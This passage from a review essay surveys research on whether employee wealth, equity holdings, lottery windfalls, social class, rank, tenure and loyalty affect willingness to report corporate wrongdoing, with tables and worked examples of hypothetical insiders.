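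A control group of 216 salaried employees without options averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 for everyone with options. The gap could easily be due to chance. Scheetz and colleagues take this as support for Sloan's doubts about whether options silence employees. But the anonymous hotline removed much of the danger of dismissal, so their experiment mainly tested whether people worry about the share price. The result is weak evidence of how an insider would act if she had to give her name.

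People with options about to vest may have been willing to report because they could sell their stock before the share price fell. Of the participants who could exercise some options the next day, 65 percent said they would sell their stock on discovering the false accounts, and 85 percent of those asked said they knew this was insider trading. They were evenly split on whether to sell before or after reporting. Someone who sells first has secure wealth that no longer depends on the share price. However, people who planned to sell were no more or less willing to report than the others, so the chance to sell may not explain the result.

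### Why stock that employees cannot sell might encourage reporting

In a 2018 experiment that Scheetz and colleagues describe, Rose, Brink and Norman compared managers holding restricted stock, which they could not yet sell, with managers holding unrestricted stock. The managers with unrestricted stock were less willing to blow the whistle. Rose and colleagues suggested that they would rather stay quiet and sell before the fraud becomes public and the price falls.

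Ivo, a hypothetical manager, has $1 million of shares in a company with false accounts. The share price will fall by 20 percent if he exposes the fraud now, but will halve if he says nothing and the fraud grows before it comes out. If he can sell today, he can get the full $1 million by keeping quiet until he has sold. After that, he has no reason to protect the share price, but reporting the fraud would draw attention to his illegal sale.

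If Ivo can't sell for several years, speaking now leaves him with $800,000. Silence leaves him with $1 million if the fraud stays hidden and $500,000 if it doesn't. On average, he does better by speaking if the chance of later discovery is above 40 percent.

Loss aversion doesn't change this threshold as long as Ivo thinks of the $1 million as his, because both choices then involve a loss and λ multiplies both equally. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88, and at that value the threshold rises to about 45 percent, because a loss of $500,000 feels less than two and a half times as bad as a loss of $200,000. In prospect theory, people facing a certain loss are often willing to gamble to avoid it, which for Ivo would mean keeping quiet.

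The argument also assumes that Ivo keeps his shares even if he loses his job. If they were instead unvested and speaking carried a 25 percent chance of dismissal, he would have $600,000 on average if he spoke, and silence would pay better unless the chance of discovery was above 80 percent. Unvested grants normally combine a ban on selling, which gives an insider a reason to report, with the loss of her shares if she is dismissed, which gives her a reason not to.

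Restricted stock also encourages reporting only when the problem is likely to hurt the company eventually. If a danger falls mainly on other people, or investors may never notice it, keeping quiet about it might not lower the share price. An insider would then have no financial reason to reveal it early.

### Rewards with real money

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) observed people making choices that could cost them money. They assigned 471 participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to small "firms" or to the public. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first did team exercises meant to build loyalty. The manager could then break the law, which doubled a fund that the firm's members shared but took $1 from each of six members of the public.

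Each employee said in advance whether she would report the manager for breaking the law. Reporting cost her $2.50 and led to a $7 fine for the manager, but it did not repay the public. In some sessions she also received a $5 reward for reporting, leaving her with a net gain of $2.50.

The researchers varied whether members of the public knew that the lawbreaking cost them money, and whether they could respond to a whistleblower by sending a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

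| Members of the public | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do not know of their loss and cannot respond | 19% | 59% |
| Do not know of their loss but can respond | 9% | 40% |
| Know of their loss but cannot respond | 23% | 21% |
| Know of their loss and can respond | 18% | 57% |

Rewards increased reporting by about 36 percentage points when the public didn't know it had been harmed and by 21 when it did. The possibility of a response seems to have discouraged employees from reporting when the public was unaware of the harm, perhaps because they expected people to see them as disloyal. The same possibility encouraged them to report when the public knew of the harm and the reward was available.

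The reward made no difference when the public knew of its loss but couldn't respond. Butler and colleagues had not predicted this. They speculated that money may have displaced the wish to do right by the victims, or that turning it down may have let employees prove their loyalty to the firm. Each condition had only about 20 to 34 employees, so the exception might also be due to chance.

The results show that modest payments can change behavior when people have real money at stake, but not that loss aversion is the reason. If losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2), going from a $2.50 loss to a $2.50 gain feels like an improvement of $7.50 rather than $5. Detecting that difference would have required a comparison with a $5 improvement that involved no loss, such as going from a $5 gain to a $10 gain.

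Employees who owed more of their earnings in the team exercises to their colleagues' correct answers were also less willing to report. Butler and colleagues used the extent of this debt as a rough measure of how indebted employees might feel. The result fits Near and Miceli's suspicion about employees who feel overpaid, although here the benefit came from colleagues.

### When an offer of money changes the question

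Money may also change how people think about reporting. *Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing* (Shipman, 2015) describes an experiment in which Cynthia Guthrie and Eileen Taylor asked 283 adults to imagine working for a company that appeared to be committing fraud. Some would receive no payment for reporting it internally, some a percentage of their salary and some a percentage of the amount involved. Half of each group were also promised protection from retaliation.

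Protection made people significantly more willing to report, mainly when they trusted the company, while payment had no significant effect. Guthrie and Taylor then offered everyone a much larger sum. Only people who had already been offered payment became more willing to report. Taylor's explanation is that the first offer had made reporting an economic decision, so a larger payment then mattered.

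Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg found a related problem with rewards that depend on a minimum recovery. ThinkAdvisor reports that American regulators pay whistleblowers only if the money recovered exceeds a threshold, $1 million at the Securities and Exchange Commission and $2 million at the Internal Revenue Service. Wainberg says that mentioning a reward leads people to weigh costs against benefits instead of thinking about doing the right thing. If the risks seem larger than the reward, people are less likely to report than if they had never heard of the program.

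A large equity grant might have the same effect, since an employee who follows the value of her shares is used to thinking about the company in financial terms, but neither experiment tested this. If it does, making an insider richer could lead her to calculate what she would lose by speaking out, while a colleague without shares would think mainly about the harm.

### Stated intentions and costly choices

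Guthrie and Taylor's participants and the option holders in Scheetz and colleagues' experiment said what they would do in an imaginary company, and their answers cost them nothing. Option holders and controls alike rated themselves well above the middle of the scale for reporting fraud. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, only about 17 percent of employees were willing to report when doing so would cost them $2.50. With a reward, about 46 percent were willing.

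Guthrie and Taylor found that an initial payment had no effect on what people said they would do, while in Butler and colleagues' experiment payment was one of the strongest influences on behaviour. The numbers are not directly comparable, because reporting false accounts to a free and anonymous hotline is easier than paying to punish a manager whose lawbreaking has earned you money. But the contrast is a reason to be cautious when people say that money would not affect them, as most also did in the Ethics Resource Center's survey.

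Even with real money at stake, the laboratory differs from a workplace. Butler and colleagues' participants earned an average of $29 each, and the researchers paid them for only one randomly chosen stage of the session. Nobody could lose a career or a friend of ten years. Participants had also only just earned the money they were risking, so they may have thought of it more as Hugo thinks of his grant than as Gita does.

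## Lottery and windfall studies of work, quitting and political action

Lotteries give people far more money than any laboratory experiment can. A winner also keeps her prize whatever she says about her employer, so the prize adds to her secure wealth without changing her stake in the company.

Lotteries also avoid the problem that rich and poor employees differ in more than their wealth, because winning depends only on luck among people who hold the same number of tickets. Picchio, Suetens and van Ours (2015), in *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, point out that people with a strong preference for work may accumulate more assets. If so, employees with large savings might stay in their jobs longer than others, even if the savings themselves made quitting more likely.

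### How researchers compare winners

People who buy more tickets are more likely to win, and they may differ from other players in ways that affect their work. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues therefore compared only Swedish players who had faced the same odds. One lottery gave prizes to holders of certain savings accounts. In its December 1990 draw, 1,509 people each won exactly one prize of a type that didn't depend on their account balance, so luck alone determined how much each won. Winners of another lottery were invited onto a morning television show, where they drew a second ticket from a stack to find out the amount. Within these groups, players' age, sex, education and earlier earnings did not predict the size of their prizes, as expected if chance decided it.

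Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used US tax records to compare earlier lottery winners with people who won later. The two groups' earnings followed almost the same path before the first group won. Picchio and colleagues studied subscribers to the Dutch State Lottery and adjusted for how much each spent on tickets.

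An older and much smaller American study, *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, provides weaker evidence. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote sent questionnaires to people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. Only 46 percent replied, and winners of bigger prizes were less likely to reply. In the full sample, players' backgrounds predicted the size of their prizes, which should not happen if luck alone determined them. Backgrounds did not predict prize size among those who had won less than $2 million.

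### Earnings and employment after a win

All four studies found that winners earned less afterwards. They disagree about how many stopped working.

| Study | People | Prizes | Change in earnings | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbens and colleagues | 496 Massachusetts players, 237 of whom won major prizes | $22,000 to $9.7 million, paid over 20 years | Down about 11 cents for each dollar received in a year | Share of the 43 biggest winners with earnings fell from 70% to 33% |
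| Cesarini and colleagues | 200,937 Swedish players | Mostly under $1,400, but almost 1,500 of at least $140,000 | Down about 1.1% of the prize each year | Down 2 percentage points per $140,000 |
| Golosov and colleagues | 90,731 American winners | At least $30,000, with a median of about $44,000 per adult after tax | Down about 2.3% of the prize each year | Down 3.7 points per $100,000 |
| Picchio and colleagues | 10,871 Dutch employees | Mostly small, with fewer than 100 above €100,000 | Down 1.2% of the prize after one year and 1.8% after three | No significant change |

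The Massachusetts figure for earnings isn't directly comparable with the others because it is measured against the yearly payment rather than the whole prize. Measured the same way, Golosov and colleagues' estimate is a drop in earnings of about 50 cents for each dollar of yearly payment. They argue that earlier American studies underestimated the response, partly by overstating how much winners had gained. Europeans responded less than Americans even on comparable measures.

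In Sweden, a $140,000 lottery prize reduced a winner's earnings by about 5.5 percent of average earnings, mostly because winners worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Earnings fell almost immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years.

Dutch law may help explain why winners in the Netherlands cut their hours but mostly kept their jobs. Since 2000, employees there have been able to change their hours without changing jobs, unless this conflicts with the employer's business interests. An employee who can get better terms by asking has less need to leave. But the Dutch sample had few large prizes, and its estimate for the third year is too imprecise to rule out an effect on employment as large as the American one.

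For every 100 kronor a married Swede won, the winner's yearly earnings fell by 0.98 kronor and the spouse's by 0.52. In Near and Miceli's theory, family support makes people more independent of their employer. These results suggest that a partner's money has that effect, though less strongly than one's own.

### Large prizes and highly paid winners

Most of these prizes were too small to live on for long. An employee who sells shares after their company goes public may gain much more. Ana, the hypothetical engineer, would add about $1.2 million to her savings by selling her vested shares.

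Among Americans in the top quarter of incomes, each $100,000 won reduced the chance of having a job by 2.3 percentage points. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, $1.2 million would reduce it by about 28 points, or about 17 using the Swedish estimate. But only about a tenth of the American prizes added more than $200,000 per adult to a household's wealth, so both projections go far beyond most of the data. Imbens and colleagues also found that the effect per dollar was smaller for the biggest winners.

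Those 43 people received an average of $160,000 a year each, in 1986 dollars. Between the year before they won and six years after, the share with any earnings fell by 37 percentage points. Among players who won only small sums, it fell by 12. Large prizes therefore seem to have led about a quarter of the big winners to stop working. However, 40 percent of the big winners were over 55 when they won, and people between 55 and 65 cut back much more than younger winners.

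H. Roy Kaplan's survey of 576 American winners gives a similar figure. Picchio and colleagues report that one in four of the 139 who had won at least $1 million stopped working, while nobody who had won less than $50,000 did.

In the American tax records, households in the top quarter of incomes gave up $3.10 of yearly earnings for every $100 they won, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter. But a given sum was less than half as likely to make top-quarter winners stop working. This suggests many of them cut back or passed up better-paid work instead.

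Age made little difference in Sweden, where lottery winners aged 21 to 34 cut their earnings about as much as older winners in the first years after winning. In the Netherlands, the effect came mainly from young, single people without children. People with nobody else to support may find it easier to give up income, and presumably also to risk losing a job by speaking out.

### Why many winners keep working

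About two-thirds of Americans say they would go on working if they won the lottery, according to research by the psychologist Scott Highhouse that appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*. For once, what people say they would do seems close to what they do. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work centrality and post-award work behavior of lottery winners*, surveyed people who had won in Iowa and Ohio. The Christian Science Monitor reports that 63 percent of 185 winners were still working full time at the same company. (Picchio and colleagues put the sample at 117.)

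In a survey of 420 Swedish lottery winners, Bengt Furåker and Anna Hedenus found, like Picchio and colleagues, that few had stopped working. Some took unpaid leave, usually for less than a month. Others reduced their hours, on average by less than ten a week.

One reason may be that people want more from a job than a salary. Arvey and colleagues asked lottery winners how important work was in their lives, and predicted that those who had won large amounts would be less likely to quit if work mattered a great deal to them. In Kaplan's survey, people with psychologically and financially rewarding jobs kept working regardless of how much they had won.

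A rich employee who stays because she loves the work has a reason to try to fix problems at the company, and she is still there to do it. But if the company dismisses her for speaking out, she loses something her savings can't replace. The earlier model would count this loss among the social costs of retaliation.

A windfall may affect winners who keep their jobs in ways that earnings records would not show. *Lottery winners do not want their winnings to change them*, from innovations-report, describes another study by Hedenus, in which winners spent cautiously but said they felt more secure, free and independent. An employee who feels this way may be more willing to contradict her manager, even if she never thinks of resigning.

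### New employers and small businesses

Lottery winners didn't change jobs more often on the whole, even though savings might allow people to leave employers they disapprove of. Cesarini and colleagues found no effect on whether Swedes changed employer, occupation or industry. Golosov and colleagues found no overall effect in the United States either, but an extra $10,000 of yearly income from a prize made people 2.2 percentage points more likely to move to an employer that paid lower wages on average, and 2.1 points less likely to move to one that paid more.

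Golosov and colleagues suggest that lottery winners accepted less pay in return for better working conditions. For some people, those conditions might include working for a company whose conduct they can defend, but shorter hours or an easier commute would produce the same pattern in tax records. Among winners in the top quarter of incomes, the main change was that fewer moved to higher-paying employers, so there is little sign that money led well-paid staff to leave one company for another.

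The evidence on self-employment is mixed. In the United States, an extra $100,000 made employees about 0.5 points more likely to become self-employed with a profit of $15,000 a year or less, an increase of 14 percent. It had no effect on their chances of starting a more profitable business. In Sweden, winning reduced income from self-employment.

Inheritances seem to have a larger effect. Golosov and colleagues cite a study by Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen in which inherited money increased moves into self-employment by 3.3 percentage points. But heirs are not a random group. Hurst and Lusardi found that people who will inherit in the future are more likely to start a business even before the money arrives. Their families may also give them contacts and confidence, or they may be counting on the money.

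The effect of a windfall is also harder to measure when people expect it. Someone who knows she will inherit can work less or take more risks before she receives anything, so a study that covers only her behavior afterwards will tend to understate the effect. Employees of a company preparing to go public can likewise expect the money, perhaps years in advance. Some may become more outspoken before they have sold a share, while others may become more careful because they don't want to lose the money they expect.

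### Political action and complaints

Political campaigning is closer to dissent than cutting one's hours is, because it means taking a public position that others may resent. The four main lottery studies didn't measure campaigning, complaints, whistleblowing or gifts to causes. They relied mostly on tax and earnings records, which don't show whether a winner joined a protest or wrote to a regulator.

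The lottery studies show that winners have more time and money for helping other people or for politics. Swedes who won $140,000 had 1.3 extra hours a week. For each extra dollar of yearly income, American winners earned about 50 cents less and, because their taxes also fell, spent about 60 cents more. These figures don't measure how much of the time or money went to other people or to politics.

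Even good evidence on winners' political behavior might not show whether money makes people more willing to speak out against an employer. Voting is secret, so an employer can't punish it, and a prize could affect how often people vote without making them any braver at work. Similarly, a winner who came to favor lower taxes would not necessarily be more willing to criticize her company. Public campaigning against a powerful industry or large donations under the giver's own name would be better evidence.

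The choice of lottery would also matter. One of the three in the Swedish study, Kombilotteriet, raises money for the Social Democratic Party. Many of its subscribers presumably already supported the party, so a prize might affect their politics differently than it would for someone with no party.

A direct test would link lottery records to complaints about employers, but it would need a very large number of winners. At the 2 percent rate of outside reporting in the Ethics Resource Center's survey, about 30 of 1,500 winners would make an outside report. If wealth increased that number by a quarter, to 37 or 38, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers would also need the names of complainants, which regulators may keep confidential.

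Complaints inside companies are more common, but employers hold the records. A survey could ask winners and matched non-winners whether they had seen wrongdoing at work and what they did about it. It would have to include people who had since left their jobs, or it would miss employees like Femi, whose savings led him to resign.

### When a company's staff become rich together

A stock market listing, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, can make many employees of one company rich at about the same time. It also changes several other things, so if more of them leave afterwards, their new wealth may not be the reason.

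Some employees may have wanted to leave earlier but waited until they could sell their shares. They would then be leaving because they no longer had to stay for the shares, rather than because wealth had given them new ambitions. Staff who liked working at a small private firm might also leave once it had to answer to public shareholders, even if they owned no shares themselves. Companies often list when investors are optimistic, which is also when rivals are hiring and new companies can raise money easily.

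Researchers could compare companies that went public with similar ones that planned to but withdrew because the market fell. This would largely remove the effect of a company's choice of when to go public. It would not separate the effect of employees' wealth from that of changes in how the company operates, since the companies that withdrew would experience neither.

Comparing colleagues would help separate the effect of wealth from the other effects of a stock market listing. Suppose two engineers do the same work, but one joined shortly before a steep rise in the share price and the other shortly after. Their stakes may differ greatly in value, although the listing changes their workplace in the same way. If the richer engineers leave more often once they can sell, wealth is a likely reason. The same comparison could show whether they object more often while still at the company.

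Where people go after they quit also matters. Those who join or found start-ups may be using their money to take a risk they couldn't afford before. The American lottery results give this idea some support, although the extra businesses made little profit. But an engineer who leaves to start a company because she has an exciting idea is not protesting against her old employer, and researchers who only count departures can't tell her apart from a colleague who left in disgust and kept quiet about it.

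### How prize money differs from shares

The table shows how a lottery prize, a grant of new shares and a sale of shares would each affect the utility that Ben, from the earlier model, loses if his employer retaliates. It assumes logarithmic utility and ignores tax.

| Change | Secure wealth | Stake at risk | Utility lost if retaliation comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $2 million | 1.10 |
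| Wins $2 million in a lottery | $3 million | $2 million | 0.51 |
| Receives $2 million of unvested shares | $1 million | $4 million | 1.61 |
| Sells half his stake and saves the money | $2 million | $1 million | 0.41 |

The prize and the new shares make Ben equally rich on paper, but the prize roughly halves what he has to fear, while the shares increase it by almost half. Selling $1 million of shares helps him slightly more than winning $2 million, because it adds to his savings and also reduces his stake. Lottery studies are therefore a better guide to how employees behave after selling shares than while their shares are still rising in value.

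An insider who became rich through her employer's shares differs from a lottery winner even after she sells them. She may feel grateful to the company for her wealth, which a lottery winner has no reason to feel. She may also have dozens of colleagues who became rich at the same time, and criticizing the company could anger friends whose remaining shares would lose value.

Some Swedish winners received their prizes in monthly installments of between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor (about $1,400 to $7,000) for 10 to 50 years. Cesarini and colleagues found that these winners cut their earnings by about as much as winners of lump sums of the same value. The installments resemble an award of shares that vests every month, except that the winners, unlike an employee with unvested shares, kept receiving their money if they quit.

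## Surveys and experiments on social class, rank and loyalty to the employer

A lottery prize gives someone little besides money, but employees who grow rich at work often also gain a senior title, their colleagues' respect and a strong sense of belonging, and many came from well-off families. Any of these could affect how willing they are to object when their employer does something wrong. Psychologists have mostly studied these factors one at a time.

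### Unethical behavior among the well-off

If wealth made people more selfish, an insider who no longer needed her salary might also care less about the people her company could harm. The best-known evidence for such an effect on selfishness is *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012), which reports seven studies of social class, meaning a person's standing in wealth, education and occupation.

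In the first two studies, observers watched drivers in California and judged their class by the make, age and appearance of their cars. At a four-way stop, 12.4 percent of 274 drivers cut in front of someone else. At a crosswalk, 34.9 percent of 152 drivers failed to stop for a pedestrian. People in expensive-looking cars did both more often. In a laboratory study, participants who had been led to feel high-ranking took an average of 1.17 candies from a jar meant for children, compared with 0.60 for those led to feel low-ranking. In another, a computer showed each participant dice rolls that always added up to 12, so anyone who reported a higher total was cheating. People who placed themselves in a higher class cheated more.

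Piff and colleagues attributed part of the difference to more favorable attitudes toward greed. They also suggested that people with money can more easily deal with the consequences of breaking rules. This resembles Near and Miceli's argument that people who depend less on their employer are more willing to challenge it. Independence could make someone freer both to do wrong and to object to wrongdoing.

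The statistical evidence was weak. In six of the seven studies, the main result had a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong 1 to 5 percent of the time. When an effect is real and the samples are large enough, most p-values should be below 0.01. Only five of the cars at the crosswalk were in the cheapest category.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the same effect. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, repeated both driving studies with larger samples and a preregistered plan, and found no evidence that high-status drivers behaved worse. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, repeated the seventh study, in which thinking about the benefits of greed had made lower-class people as willing to behave unethically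 as upper-class people. Their results were mixed, according to FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in a database of replications. When they pooled their data with the original data, greed did not alter the link between class and behavior.

The largest test is *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025), which covered 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. It repeated Piff and colleagues' salary negotiation study, in which participants imagine they are an employer who knows that a job will soon disappear, and say how likely they would be to tell this to an applicant who wants long-term work. Among the original 108 participants, upper-class people were less honest. In the new samples they were slightly more honest in three countries, with no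 clear difference in Switzerland. The original finding is therefore weak evidence that rich insiders would be less troubled by wrongdoing than poorer ones.

### Misdelivered letters and other tests of generosity

In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) observed people who did not know they were being studied. They deliberately misdelivered letters to 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households averaged about €2.5 million in wealth, more than 90 times as much as the poor ones. Each see-through envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either cash or a bank card that only the grandson could use.

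| Contents of the envelope | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Card that only the grandson could use | 85.6% | 47.8% |
| Cash | 76.7% | 27.8% |
| Both combined | 81% | 38% |

A poor household has more use for €20, which could explain the gap for cash but not for the card. The strain of being short of money seems to explain part of the remaining gap. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return a letter with each week since the last payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After adjusting for this and for the distance to a mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found a gap of 31 points for the card, which they could not explain. In an earlier working paper, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, they had concluded that the main difference between the two groups was that the rich have more money.

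Financial strain probably doesn't keep a well-paid engineer quiet. If the experiment shows that relief from money worries leaves people freer to think of others, most of that benefit would come well before someone's first million. Returning a letter is also unlike whistleblowing in that it takes about three minutes and upsets nobody.

Broader evidence shows a much smaller difference in the same direction. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Social class and prosociality*, combined 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people and found a correlation of 0.065 between higher class and helping others, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation between people. The correlation was also 0.065 when others could see the good deed, but only 0.016 when they could not, so upper-class people may be generous partly to gain approval. Someone who helps for that reason might give to a hospital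 but hesitate to accuse her own company, because her colleagues would resent the accusation.

The average also hides differences between situations. In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke reanalysed 245 of these studies and found that the link with class depended on whether helping cost money and whether the helper met the person in need. They argue that working-class people feel more connected to others, which prompts them to help face to face, while a shortage of money keeps them from giving expensive help.

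Whistleblowing can be very expensive, so on this account the rich should be more willing to do it. When the victim is a colleague, the tendency to help people face to face might make a less well-off employee quicker to speak up. That advantage disappears when the victims are strangers who might be harmed by a product years later, because no one involved has met them. None of these studies measured whistleblowing, so this is only an analogy.

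### Feeling in control

Some older findings about class held up in Batruch and colleagues' data. In all four countries, people who placed themselves higher in society had a stronger sense of agency (the feeling that they could act effectively). The correlation was 0.32 in the United States and between 0.15 and 0.23 elsewhere. They also persisted longer with their goals. They were less averse to risk in every country but Switzerland, where the difference was too small to be certain.

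These traits should make dissent more likely. According to research on voice by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, people speak up mainly when they think it will have an impact. Someone used to getting results may expect her complaint to get results too. If so, an upbringing that taught an employee to expect people to listen might matter more than the money she made later, since a sudden fortune from shares would not necessarily give her the same confidence.

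The evidence doesn't show that class produces these traits. People who feel in control may rate their own standing more highly, and the links were weaker when the researchers measured class by income or education rather than self-rating. Higher-class people also scored higher on entitlement everywhere except Switzerland. An entitled employee may be quicker to complain about the company's treatment of her but not of anyone else.

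### Rank and felt power

Kennedy and Anderson (2017), in *Hierarchical Rank and Principled Dissent*, found that senior people object less to unethical practices. In their first study, which used survey data on more than 11,000 employees, those of higher rank were less likely to dissent. This could be because companies promote people who don't make trouble, so Kennedy and Anderson also ran two experiments in which they varied participants' rank. In the experiments, high rank reduced dissent. High-ranking participants identified more strongly with their group and saw its unethical practices as more acceptable.

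In the earlier economic model, the insider knows that something is wrong and weighs what she would lose by speaking out. A senior employee of the kind Kennedy and Anderson describe stays quiet because she sees little that needs reporting, not because she is afraid, so extra savings wouldn't make her more willing to speak out.

Research on power, by contrast, seems to show that people who feel powerful are more willing to express their own views. In *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*, Galinsky and colleagues (2008) reported five experiments in which they made some participants feel powerful, for example by having them recall having power over someone. These participants conformed less to other people's opinions. In *An Approach-Inhibition Model of Employee Silence*, Morrison, See and Pan (2015) found in three studies that employees who felt more powerful withheld fewer ideas and concerns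 from their supervisors. The strength of this link depended on how open the supervisor seemed.

Both sets of findings can be right if power affects whether people say what they think and rank also affects what they think. In the economic model, feeling powerful lowers p, the insider's estimate of the chance of retaliation, and identifying with the company lowers B, the value the insider places on speaking. Ben, the insider with $1 million in savings and $2 million at stake, would lose 1.10 units of utility if his employer retaliated. Suppose a promotion halves the risk of retaliation.

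| Ben's situation | Chance of retaliation | He speaks if B is above | His B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promotion | 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Silent |
| Promoted, same views | 25% | 0.27 | 0.40 | Speaks |
| Promoted, and half as troubled by the problem | 25% | 0.27 | 0.20 | Silent |

The studies' methods differ in ways that fit this explanation. A participant who recalls a moment of power in a laboratory gains no group to be loyal to, whereas an employee who is promoted spends years meeting, making decisions and forming friendships with other leaders. Morrison and colleagues also studied ideas and concerns of all kinds, many of which a loyal manager would be glad to raise, while Kennedy and Anderson studied only ethical objections.

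If this is correct, an insider would be most outspoken when she has power but little attachment to the people in charge. A well-paid specialist who has never managed anyone could be in that position, as could a former employee who has sold her shares, but a founder or vice president with the same savings probably isn't. Galinsky and colleagues also found that powerful people relied more on their own values when dealing with others, so independence may have the most effect on insiders who were already concerned.

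### Tenured professors

University tenure is roughly comparable to secure wealth because it protects a professor's salary almost regardless of what she says. Universities defend tenure by arguing that it frees scholars to speak.

Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson (2006) tested this belief in *Is Tenure Justified?* They gave 1,004 faculty members at leading American institutions hypothetical dilemmas about teaching, research and misconduct, and asked how colleagues would respond. The respondents expected full professors to be the most willing to teach unpopular courses, pursue controversial research and report wrongdoing. They expected associate professors to be less willing, including those with tenure. Promotion to full professor seemed to matter more than tenure.

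A tenured associate professor can't easily lose her job, but the colleagues she might offend will vote on her next promotion. A rich employee is in a similar position if she still hopes for a bigger role, a larger grant of shares or a place on an important project, because her savings protect what she already has but do little to help her get these.

The finding about full professors seems to conflict with Kennedy and Anderson's, but full professors are senior without being part of management. They no longer need to impress anyone and often identify more with their discipline than with their university. The survey also recorded beliefs about colleagues, not actual behavior. Respondents generally thought others were more likely to use their academic freedom than they were, so the true figures could be lower for every rank.

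### Identification with the employer

Organizational identification is the degree to which people define themselves by membership in their organization. It can lead employees to object, because an employee who feels that the company's conduct reflects on her has a reason to want it to behave well. The corporate whistleblowers whom Near and Miceli described as very loyal went to management first for that reason.

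Identifying strongly with an employer can also lead people to do wrong on its behalf. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell surveyed employees about whether they would, for example, exaggerate a product's quality or hide damaging information from the public to help their employer. Across two studies, strong identification made people more willing to do this when they also believed strongly in returning favors.

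An engineer whose shares in her company have made her rich might keep the company's secrets in return, if she is grateful for the shares and tends to repay favors. Umphress and colleagues measured what people said they would do and did not study wealth, so their results don't show how strong this effect would be or whether it would fade after she sold the shares.

Experiments on loyalty have produced conflicting results. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) encouraged people to value fairness over loyalty, which increased actual reporting of misconduct in an online marketplace. Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016) reminded people of their loyalty to a group, which made them more willing to blow the whistle. The effect of loyalty may depend largely on what a person thinks it requires. When a laboratory's leaders abandon its stated mission, someone devoted to the mission could feel obliged to protest,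 while someone devoted to the leaders would feel obliged to defend them.

Bergemann and Aven point out that employees usually feel more attached to the people they work with every day than to the organization as a whole. They cite a study of the US Naval Academy in which loyalty to peers kept 30 percent of midshipmen from reporting honor code violations they had witnessed. Tight groups can also embolden their members, who expect support if someone outside the group retaliates. A close-knit safety team might therefore readily challenge the sales department but hesitate to admit that its own tests were careless.

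### Losing a place among the elite

Working for a famous company gives people a standing that they lose when they leave in anger. Marr and Thau (2014), in *Falling from Great (and Not-So-Great) Heights*, studied how people perform after losing status. Professional baseball players who lost a salary arbitration performed worse afterwards if they had started with high status, but not if they had started with low status. Laboratory experiments gave similar results, and Marr and Thau concluded that losing status is a greater threat to the self-image of people who have more of it.

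These studies examined reactions to a loss that had already happened. It seems plausible that people foresee this and keep quiet to avoid it, but the studies did not show that. The earlier model can illustrate how much it might matter. When retaliation caused each of them 0.5 units of social harm, Carla, who has $20 million in savings, lost much less than Ben. But if her greater prominence raised her social harm to 1.5 units, her total loss would be 1.60, the same as his.

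How much status an insider risks by criticizing her company also depends on whose opinion counts. She could lose nearly all of her standing if her closest friends all work there, while an insider with a reputation among outside scientists might lose some admirers and gain others.

### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

The most detailed evidence on who reports wrongdoing comes from a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board that Bergemann and Aven also used. The board invited 71,970 federal employees, and 42,020 responded. Dungan, Young and Waytz, in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (2019), compared respondents who had reported wrongdoing with those who had kept quiet about it.

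About 90 percent of the 42,020 respondents had seen nothing wrong in the past year, so the relevant sample is much smaller. Of the 3,770 who had seen wrongdoing, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act and 1,312 told nobody. Dungan and colleagues left out most of the rest because those people had told only friends, family, coworkers or unnamed others. Of the people they compared, 57 percent had reported the wrongdoing.

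They grouped the survey's questions into 14 topics and tested them all together. The table gives the most relevant results. Each figure is the change in the odds of reporting when an employee's average answer was one point higher on a four- or five-point scale.

| Topic | Change in the odds of reporting |
|---|---|
| Concern for others and for society | +32% |
| Understanding what watchdog agencies do | +16% |
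| Seeing the organization as fair | +13% |
| Importance of bonuses, advancement and other benefits | +5%, possibly due to chance |
| Fear of reprisal | No difference |
| Loyalty to coworkers and the organization | −12% |
| Importance of anonymity and protection | −15% |
| Doubts about the evidence or its seriousness | −17% |

For an employee with a 57 percent chance of reporting, one more point of concern for others would raise that chance to about 64 percent, while one more point of loyalty would lower it to about 54 percent.

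Employees who worried more about reprisals were just as likely to have reported wrongdoing, but this is limited evidence against the idea that savings make people more outspoken by making retaliation less frightening. The questions about fear covered promotions, performance awards, training, favors, appraisals and a manager's patience with small mistakes, but not dismissal, the danger that savings protect against best. Employees also described their fears after they had decided whether to report, and some may have become more fearful because of what happened next. Those who cared most about protection did report less, which suggests that safety mattered in some form.

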